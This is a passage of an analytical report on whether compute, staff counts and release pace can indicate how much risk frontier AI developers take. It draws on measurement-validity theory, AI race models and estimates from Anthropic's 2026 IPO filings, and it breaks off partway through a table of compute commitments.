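# Compute, headcount and release pace as indicators of how much risk AI developers take

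## What a measure of a developer's risk-taking has to show

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models write software and carry out research tasks, and some of the same abilities could help an attacker break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A developer that starts a large training run or releases a model therefore accepts some chance of harm in return for what it hopes to gain. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon with the help of its AI system. They add that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

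Outsiders cannot watch that decision, but they can see, at least roughly, how much computing capacity ("compute") a developer pays for, whom it employs and how often it releases a model. Regulators, investors and researchers use these quantities as indicators, from which they infer how much risk the developer takes. An indicator can be trusted only if it agrees with an independent measure, meaning an assessment of risk made by a different method. Candidates include safety tests, incident records and expert ratings such as the AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

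### Hazard, residual risk and risk-taking

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000, which covers organisations of every kind, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres takes more risk under ISO 31000 but may take no more under Guide 51. This report is concerned only with harm to people and society, so spending is an awkward guide to the risk that matters here.

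The risk lexicon of OPSS, the UK's product safety office, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". For an AI model, the size of the hazard is the harm the model could do without safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit that harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output, restricting who may use it, and protecting it against theft. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with safeguards in place. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, gives the simplest way to calculate it, which is to multiply the probability of the undesired event by its consequences.

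Suppose company A has a model with a hazard of 100, in arbitrary units of harm, and safeguards that fail 1% of the time. Its residual risk is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Company B has a model with a hazard of 10 and safeguards that fail 20% of the time, so its residual risk is 10 × 0.20 = 2. Judged by hazard alone, A looks ten times more dangerous than B, but it carries half the residual risk. The ranking depends on the failure rates, which outsiders know least about. If A's safeguards failed 3% of the time instead, its residual risk would be 3, which is higher than B's.

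The chemical industry made company A's case to the public decades ago. Lees (1982), in *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, describes attempts to win acceptance for such plants by calculating that a very large hazard can carry a very small risk, an approach that "has not been an unqualified success". Hesitation is reasonable, because the small probability usually comes from the operator, and because an expected value gives the same score to a 1% chance of 100 units of harm and a 50% chance of 2 units, which most people would not treat alike. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, avoid the second problem by defining risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. This definition keeps rare catastrophes visible but no longer gives a single number for ranking companies.

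Risk-taking is how much expected harm a developer chooses to accept for a given gain in speed, capability or revenue, which is different from residual risk. Suppose that one more month of testing would have cut the failure rate of A's safeguards from 1% to 0.2%, and that of B's from 20% to 16%. Both companies know this and release without the extra month. A has accepted 100 × 0.008 = 0.8 units of expected harm for a month's lead, and B has accepted 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. So A is the bigger risk-taker, even though its residual risk is lower. Kaplan and Garrick remark that nobody can avoid risk, only choose between risks. A measure of risk-taking therefore has to include the alternatives a developer had, with the gains and expected harm of each, as well as the residual risk.

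If B believes that its safeguards fail 2% of the time when they really fail 20% of the time, much of its residual risk comes from ignorance, and B may not have taken that risk by choice. Whether B chose to remain ignorant depends on what it could have found out and how hard that would have been. An outsider who sees only the resulting harm cannot easily tell a reckless company from a badly informed one.

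### Totals, shares and rates

Analysts get figures for compute, headcount and release pace in different arithmetical forms, and mistaking one form for another causes a good deal of confusion.

A total is an amount, such as a company's headcount or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm if nothing restrains it, so the total is somewhat related to hazard, but it is unrelated to how often safeguards fail. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter, because regulators can measure it easily and forecast it early. The EU's AI Act uses it this way, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues consider tests of a model's capabilities a better proxy. They think direct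 estimates of risk would be best in principle but are still highly unreliable.

The safety share of research compute is the fraction of a developer's computing capacity for building and testing models that goes to safety work, and the safety share of staff is the fraction of employees who do that work. These shares are evidence of a developer's priorities but little evidence of whether its safety effort is sufficient. A developer with 1,000 researchers and a safety share of 5% has 50 people on safety, while one with 100 researchers and a share of 20% has 20. The team of 50 gives more protection if one set of tests serves a model of any size, but if the work grows with the number of models and users, the share may be the better guide. A developer that doubles its research compute without changing its safety compute also halves its safety share, even though its safety effort is the same.

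Release pace is a rate, the number of new models a developer releases in a given period. Regulators in older industries often state their limits on risk as rates, and Koessler and colleagues cite two. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Such limits work because one flight-hour is much like another, but AI releases vary far more. Suppose one developer releases twelve small updates in a year, each with an expected harm of 0.01, and another releases two major models, each with an expected harm of 0.5. The second developer has the slower pace but creates over eight times the expected harm, 1 compared with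 0.12.

A company could double its compute, keep 10% of its staff on safety work and halve its release pace in the same year. An analyst could then conclude that its risk-taking had risen, stayed the same or fallen, depending on the indicator used. Choosing between these conclusions requires evidence about what each indicator measures.

### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

Psychologists worked through this problem in the 1950s because they also wanted to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. The most straightforward check is to compare a test with a criterion, an outcome that matters in itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the term "predictive validity" when the investigator obtains the criterion some time after the test. A block-manipulation test can be useful to an employer who doesn't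 care about that skill if the score predicts something the employer does care about. Release pace would have predictive validity as an indicator of risk-taking if the developers that released fastest in one year had more, or worse, incidents in the next.

Incidents, however, are a poor criterion. The harms that worry people most are rare or have not happened, and a company that discloses its failures will have a longer record than one that hides them. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases like this, where no criterion is fully adequate. The investigator then has to establish what they call construct validity, by asking which underlying quality would explain the whole pattern of results. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship.) The test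 might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The weak correlations matter as much as the strong ones, because they make it fairly safe to rule out ambition as the explanation.

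Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into explicit requirements. An indicator has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same thing obtained by independent methods. It has discriminant validity if it does not merely track something it should differ from. To check both, the investigator measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method, and preferably more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.

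Many tests of the time failed. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and a word-association test covered the same traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child and very little about courtesy. A test of "social intelligence" also failed. Three of its parts correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with unlike parts of an ordinary mental ability test, which gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

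Both failures can also occur when measuring AI companies. Larger developers have more compute, staff, products and users to report that something went wrong, so company size could fully explain a correlation between total compute and incident counts. Size would then be a confound, a third factor that affects the indicator but not risk-taking, or affects both. Cronbach and Meehl note that an item on a children's intelligence test that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect, and an indicator of risk-taking that correlated 0.95 with revenue should be equally suspect. A halo can arise when every measure comes from a company's own publications, because a developer that writes long and candid reports may look good on safety staffing, testing and policy alike. Indicators also need to be independent of the grades they are compared with. If raters mark a company down for hurried releases, release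 pace is already part of their grades, and finding later that the two agree adds little evidence.

When an indicator and an independent measure disagree, either may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" and the psychiatrists' ratings against which it might be checked, and conclude that in some situations the criterion is no more valid than the test. They also give the example of the first thermometers, which had to agree with people's sense of hot and cold. Mercury proved so much more regular than that sense that the thermometer eventually replaced it as the standard. No measure of AI risk has reached that stage, and expert ratings should not automatically take precedence over a count of staff.

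Statisticians have since built far more elaborate models on Campbell and Fiske's table. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent proposal to extend the framework, use of these models remains limited, partly because the calculations often fail to reach a solution. Because there are few frontier developers to compare, the data probably can't support anything more complex than the original method of inspecting the correlations.

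### How measurement error weakens a correlation

Even a valid indicator can look useless if analysts measure it unreliably. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. Statistically, it is the fraction of the variation in the measured values that comes from real differences between the companies. A reliability of 1 means there is no random error, and 0.5 means that half of the variation is random error.

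The British psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how noise affects a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between release pace and residual risk is 0.6, the analyst's figures for release pace have a reliability of 0.5, and the independent measure of risk has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6 × 0.548, or about 0.33. The relationship appears to account for 11% of the variation, when it actually accounts for 36% (0.6 squared). *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that increasing the number of observations does not remove this difference; it only gives a more precise estimate of the weakened figure.

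The loss matters a great deal in a small industry. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 at the conventional 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 20 companies. If noise lowers the correlation to 0.33, the researcher needs about 70, which is more than the number of frontier AI developers. A study that finds no significant relationship between an indicator and a measure of risk may therefore have missed a real one because both were noisy.

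Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of the true correlation from the observed one. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts that this was poorly received at first. Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the day, had reported a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers' mental traits. Spearman corrected the figure for error to 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula was clearly wrong, since it could give correlations greater than 1. (With the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.6 would "correct" to 1.10.) Spearman attributed such results to sampling error and recommended setting them to 1. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, reports the more modest view that the correction does not improve the measures or their predictive power, but can help to show whether a low correlation comes from measurement error or from a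 real absence of any relationship.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, which they often will not be for AI companies. If an analyst estimates both a company's research compute and its staff numbers from the same doubtful revenue figure, a mistake in that figure pushes both estimates in the same direction, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one. Spearman distinguished "accidental" errors from "regular" ones and claimed the formula only for the accidental kind. A company that counts its public-policy department as safety staff every year makes a regular error, which repeated counts will not reveal because they all include the same mistake.

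### Goodhart's law

Everything so far assumes that developers do not care what the indicators show. If they do care, the indicators can become less valid. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority tries to use it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The law was first applied to finance, where McIntyre (2000) explains that it holds because institutions can easily devise new types of assets and so move their business out of whatever category the authorities are watching. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern extended the idea to the inspection of British universities, writing in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) that audit "does more than monitor".

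AI developers can similarly improve how they score on a measure without necessarily reducing expected harm. A legal threshold for training compute gives a company a reason to stop just below it, or to shift effort to a stage of development that the count leaves out. If investors or raters reward a high share of safety staff, the cheapest response is to give existing engineers a new job title. A company criticised for its release pace can update an old model without changing the name, or keep a new one for its own staff. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that metrics fail in several distinct ways, and relabelling is only the crudest. A developer might actually hire 100 safety researchers and intend to use them well, but give them no say over what it releases.

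Indicators differ in how easily a company can change them without changing its conduct. A company can change job titles with almost no effort. It is harder to misstate how much time outside evaluators had with a model before its release, provided that the evaluators publish the figure themselves. If safety staffing correlated with later incidents in years when nobody paid attention to staffing, the correlation may not hold once regulators or customers begin to reward safety staffing, so analysts have to test it again on data from after that date.

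## What theoretical models of AI races predict

The builder of a mathematical model of an AI race knows exactly how much risk each developer in it takes, which nobody knows about the real industry. The model shows how compute, the share of staff working on safety, and release pace would change with that risk. Its results follow from assumptions rather than accident records, so they cannot establish that an indicator works, but they do show what an analyst must assume to use one.

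### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

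The maximum capability, μ, represents the importance of skill. Skimping on safety can raise a score by at most 1, which matters a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but very little if they range from 0 to 10.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e × n), or total safety (s = 1) if that figure exceeds 1.

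If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e and takes large risks when its margin is small.

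With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another, and it falls as skill becomes more important. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only the weaker teams skimp on safety and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and an importance of skill (μ) of 6, the probability of disaster is 2.1% for two teams but 0.5% for five. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, a race can also be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if they know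 only their own.

In this model, the score is the closest thing to observed speed. When five teams have maximum enmity and each knows its own capability, a team of capability x chooses safety x/5 and scores 4x/5, so the fastest team is also the most cautious. With only two teams, the same team would choose safety x/2 and score x/2. Every team therefore becomes faster and less safe when the field grows from two teams to five. This means pace can be a good guide to how an industry's caution changes over time but a bad guide to which companies are more cautious in the same year.

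These results assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points to a weaker condition for a race to the bottom, namely that responsible development adds less to speed than other investments would, even if it adds something. Even this condition can fail if unsafe products lose customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on another company's language model and bear the cost of its errors, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition between these companies generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier of the model may spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm people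 who are neither buyers nor sellers, so his result does not refute the racing models, but it does mean that strong competition alone is not evidence of low safety spending.

### Cheaper compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, bring compute into the race explicitly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (an amount X_p) and safety (an amount X_s). Two formulas then apply:

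performance p = B × X_p^β

odds of causing no disaster = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ

The constants A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to compute. The important parameter, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone.

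Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and that α and β are both 0.5. The price of compute then falls enough that the developer buys four times as much, keeping the same split between performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 4^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, the factor is 1.41 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 92.7%. If θ is 1.5, the factor is 0.71 and the chance falls to 86.4%. The developer's total compute, safety share and performance are the same in both cases, but risk falls in the first and rises in the second.

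Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose their splits strategically. Cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is above α/β and raises it if θ is below. They cite substantial experimental evidence that performance follows this kind of formula, but acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute. Growth in total compute is thus evidence of growing risk only for someone who already believes that θ is high.

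The distribution of compute also affects safety. Giving one developer a small discount on compute can reduce safety, but a large enough discount brings the probability of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can win while being careful. Even subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes the outcome less safe, because it can make the race closer. Jensen and colleagues obtained these results by solving the model numerically for chosen parameters, with a fixed set of developers that cannot enter or leave the race. Within those limits, the developer with the most compute may be either the safest or the most dangerous, and its lead over the others is a better indicator of risk than its total compute.

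An industry can also shift resources from safety to speed while its total compute stays constant, so a count of its chips would not show the change. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed.

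### The same compute and pace with a different risk

The models so far leave out customers, who use a large part of a developer's compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes them in a model of one developer during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Catastrophe in this model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Much of the scenario comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed.

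The developer divides its compute between capability research (a share x), safety research (s) and customers (i), and the three shares add up to 1. Total compute K doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the work. Because of the square root, a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. If it cuts its research share from 50% to 25%, the pace at a given date and level of capability falls to 71% of what it was. The period ends only 4.1 months later, at month 22.1 instead of month 18, because the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

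Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which grows each month by

0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%)]

Half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something just by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. The monthly rate of catastrophe is then

(state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

State risk is the danger per month of using a model of a given capability. Step risk is the danger of each gain in capability, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. If the monthly rates add up to H, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H).

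With 50% of compute in research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to H = 1.39. Gan took the 75% as an input from the AI Futures Project's example and scaled the dangers to reproduce it.

Now suppose the developer raises the safety share to 14.8% and takes all of the extra compute from customers, who keep 35.2%. The bracket in the learning formula rises from 1 to 1.36, so knowledge grows 36% faster. By month 18 the stock of knowledge is 2.11 instead of 1.55, which reduces the rate of catastrophe to 12% of its unprotected level instead of 21%. Over the full period, H falls to 0.86 and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57.7%. Total compute is unchanged and the research share is still 50%, so every level of capability arrives on the same date as before.

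An outsider who tracked only this developer's chip purchases and release dates could not distinguish a 75% chance of catastrophe from a 57.7% chance. The difference would show up in the share of compute spent on safety and in the service customers receive. Even the safety share is informative only if it is measured at the right time. For example, Gan also tests a schedule in which the developer spends 25.8% of compute on safety until capability reaches 0.3 (at about month 12, according to his formula for arrival dates) and 5% from then on.

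| Research / safety / customers | Delay to capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45 throughout | None | 75.0% |
| 50 / 14.8 / 35.2 throughout | None | 57.7% |
| 50 / 25.8 / 24.2 until about month 12, then 50 / 5 / 45 | None | 52.1% |

The schedule that starts with 25.8% is no worse for customers than a constant 14.8%, and it works better because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. An audit in month 15 would find the same 50/5/45 split at this developer as at one that had run at full speed from the start.

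All of these percentages are scenario assumptions or follow from them, and Gan says they are not estimates. He chose the 50/5/45 split himself, using Anthropic's published figures as a rough guide. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's figure for a different policy, a regime of outside risk assessments and government caps. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead of 75%, the best schedule he tested that doesn't slow research lowers it to about 14%, compared with 51% in the main case.

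The qualitative result requires only that safety compute reduces risk and that taking it from customers leaves capability research unaffected. The second assumption is more doubtful, because customers' payments help to buy the next generation of chips, whereas in the model compute grows at the same rate however badly the developer serves them. Safety research may also speed up capability research, which would change the dates. These objections make it less likely that two developers with different safety shares would look exactly alike, but they don't make total compute or pace a good measure of risk.

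### When slowing down adds risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a distinction it credits to Bostrom between step risk, which depends on how far capability advances and not on how quickly, and state risk, which accumulates with time. If step risk were the only danger, a slow developer would run the same total risk as a fast one that had learned equally little. For a developer that learns nothing about safety, the paper calculates total risk by multiplying the state risk at each level by the time spent there, then adding the step risks. A slower path therefore increases this developer's total risk, because it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

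A slow pace is a sign of caution only if the developer learns something useful in the meantime. Suppose that running a model carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe per month and that training its successor carries a one-time risk of 5%. A developer that waits six months before training the successor takes a total risk of about 1.2% + 5% = 6.2%. One that waits twelve months takes about 2.4% + 5% = 7.4%. If it uses the extra six months for safety research that cuts the training risk to 3%, its total falls to about 5.4%, which is lower than the faster developer's.

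In Gan's main scenario, with a 50/14.8/35.2 split, a slightly slower pace lowers total risk because the extra knowledge reduces risk more than five times as much as the longer exposure increases it. If safety research were a tenth as productive as assumed, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge, and slowing down without adding safety compute would raise the risk. The effect reverses at 16.3% of the assumed productivity. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, so it is hard to be confident about which side of that threshold a real developer is on.

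The danger of a given pace may also depend on where the developer starts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance and a safety threshold that rises over time. While both firms are below the threshold, they can race without risk. If they start 6 units below it and advance by 1 unit a month while it rises by 0.5, they can race safely for 12 months. Under the pacing strategy, they then advance only as fast as the threshold rises, but a firm that has fallen behind races at full speed until it catches up. So while the leader moves along the threshold, the faster firm is the one farther below it. Release dates alone could not distinguish this harmless catching up from dangerous racing above the threshold.

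### Safety measures that make developers faster

In Gan's model with several competing developers, pace and risk can move in opposite directions. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of every company, so each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan sets the strength of this contest so that three racing developers each put 50% of their compute into research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Because he chose this starting case, the model's predictions are about how outcomes change from it.

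With two developers, the research share falls to 11% and the probability of catastrophe to 53%. With four or five, the research share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability to 81%. Here pace and risk rise together, as they do for most settings in *Racing to the Precipice*. This result depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given research share, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous whether it has two developers or five. If each additional developer instead brings its own full share of danger, research shares, and therefore pace, can fall as the field grows while total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

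Requiring more safety work has the opposite effect on pace. If a rule forces all three developers to spend 10% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they raise research from 50% to 58.9%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 67.5%. At 25% safety, they put the remaining 75% into research, and the probability falls to 53.6%. The developers speed up because additional safety makes speed less dangerous. An analyst who relied on pace would therefore conclude that risk had risen, when in the 25% case it had fallen by more than 20 percentage points. The safety share would correctly indicate that risk had fallen, but an analyst who relied on it might overestimate the benefit, because faster research offsets part of it. The result assumes that developers choose freely how to divide the rest of their compute, and it leaves out revenue from customers, which would give them a reason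 not to shift everything to research.

### One pace, several levels of caution

*Racing to the Precipice* defines a team's score as its capability minus its safety level, so even an exact score doesn't determine either number. A team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.6, as does a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.1. The chance of disaster is 20% if the first team wins and 90% if the second does.

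Compute adds another way to reach the same speed. The following three invented developers all follow Gan's square-root rule, in which pace is productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute:

| Developer | Research productivity | Total compute | Research compute | Pace | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 2 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 10 | 10 (20%) |
| Well supplied | 1 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 10 | 20 (10%) |
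| Incautious | 1 | 125 | 100 (80%) | 10 | 1.25 (1%) |

The skilled, well-supplied and incautious developers all move at the same pace, but for different reasons. The skilled one has better researchers or methods, the well-supplied one has cheap chips, and the incautious one has taken compute from safety and customers. Total compute doesn't identify the incautious developer either, because it has more than one of the others and less than the other.

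Safety compute does identify it, whether measured as a share or as an amount, but the two measures rank the others differently. In Gan's baseline, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, which favours the skilled developer with its 20%. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, safety at a given level of performance depends on the amount, which favours the well-supplied developer with its 20 units. Choosing between the measures therefore requires an assumption about how safety research works.

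Neither model includes headcount. Jensen and colleagues leave out labour partly for simplicity and partly because a company can respond more easily to a change in the price of compute than to a change in researchers' wages. One could treat safety staff as another input to safety with its own productivity, but neither model includes a value for that productivity.

Gan says that testing his predictions would require data on research compute, on customers' use and idle capacity, on progress in capability, and on how much particular safety work reduces the assessed risk. Outsiders have at least rough figures for some of the first three. They would need a measure of risk reduction itself for the fourth, and Gan rules out counting publications or evaluation tasks as a substitute.

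## Compute in company accounts and outside estimates

For years frontier AI developers kept their computing bills private, and outsiders relied on leaks, chip counts and press reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its accounts public on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and trading began two days later, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. Few documents give outsiders a better chance to estimate a developer's research compute from its total spending.

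### A lower bound on Anthropic's research compute

Anthropic spent $8.95bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33bn it spent a year earlier. The share that went into research matters most for assessing risk, because research produces the next, more capable model, while customers use existing ones. Anthropic doesn't disclose this share, and describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". However, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the accounts to calculate a bound on it.

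The calculation starts from the cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver what it sells. For Anthropic this is essentially the cost of running Claude for paying customers, and it came to $2.38bn. That figure may include expenses other than compute, so the compute used to serve these customers cost at most $2.38bn, or 27% of the total. Subtracting this leaves at least $6.57bn. Some of that paid for free use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost no more than $640m. Subtracting this as well leaves at least $5.93bn, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

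| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |

Both percentages in the last row are minimums, so the rise from 51% to 66% doesn't prove that the research share grew. The true share in 2025 could have been well above 51%. But the minimum for 2026 in dollars is about 2.5 times everything Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2025, so spending on training, research and internal use must have grown at least that much.

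The estimate for free users is imprecise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) puts Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships at $120m for the first half of 2025, almost exactly the maximum for free access in the table. Anthropic seems likely to book free use as a marketing cost. If it does, free users probably cost less than $120m, and the minimum for research is somewhat too low.

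Internal use has the opposite effect. When an Anthropic engineer has Claude write code for a billing page, the compute is counted with training runs, although it contributes nothing to the next model. If such use cost $1bn in the first half of 2026, the minimum for training and research alone would fall from $5.93bn to $4.93bn, or 55%. But when Claude writes the code for a training experiment, its use is part of the research, and this kind of use may be growing quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a risk factor, added on 2 November, in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A developer whose models do much of its research would find it hard to separate internal use from research compute even with perfect records.

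### What a dollar of compute buys

Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute, because prices differ between contracts. Anthropic spent $9.9bn on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About half of this, $5.0bn, paid for short-term capacity, which Anthropic says currently costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The article gives no figure for the difference.

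If short-term compute costs twice as much as compute under a long contract, the $5.0bn bought what $2.5bn would have bought under a long contract, and the whole quarter's capacity was worth $7.4bn at long-contract prices. The second-quarter bill was about $5.55bn, based on the 48% of revenue reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Spending rose by 78% between the two quarters, but capacity would have risen by only a third if Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter. An analyst who used spending to measure compute growth would have estimated more than twice the real rate.

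Dividing compute costs by revenue creates a different problem, because the ratio can fall while compute spending rises. Anthropic's compute costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third. That share fell because revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the compute bill nearly quadrupled. The ratio helps investors judge whether the company can pay for its chips, but it is a very weak indicator of harm.

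### Counts of Anthropic's future commitments

Between late September and early November 2026, press reports put Anthropic's future compute commitments at $518bn, then over $600bn, then up to $807bn and finally $895bn. Anthropic signed new contracts in this period, but the figures also cover different things, so the rise of more than 70% in five weeks does not show how much its commitments grew.

| Amount | What it covers |
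|---|---|
| $518bn | Minimum spending over a decade, from a confidential draft reported in late September |
| Over $600bn | The same kind of total in a later draft, reported on 20 October |
| $637bn | Sum of the contracts with seven named suppliers in the S-1 of 26 October |
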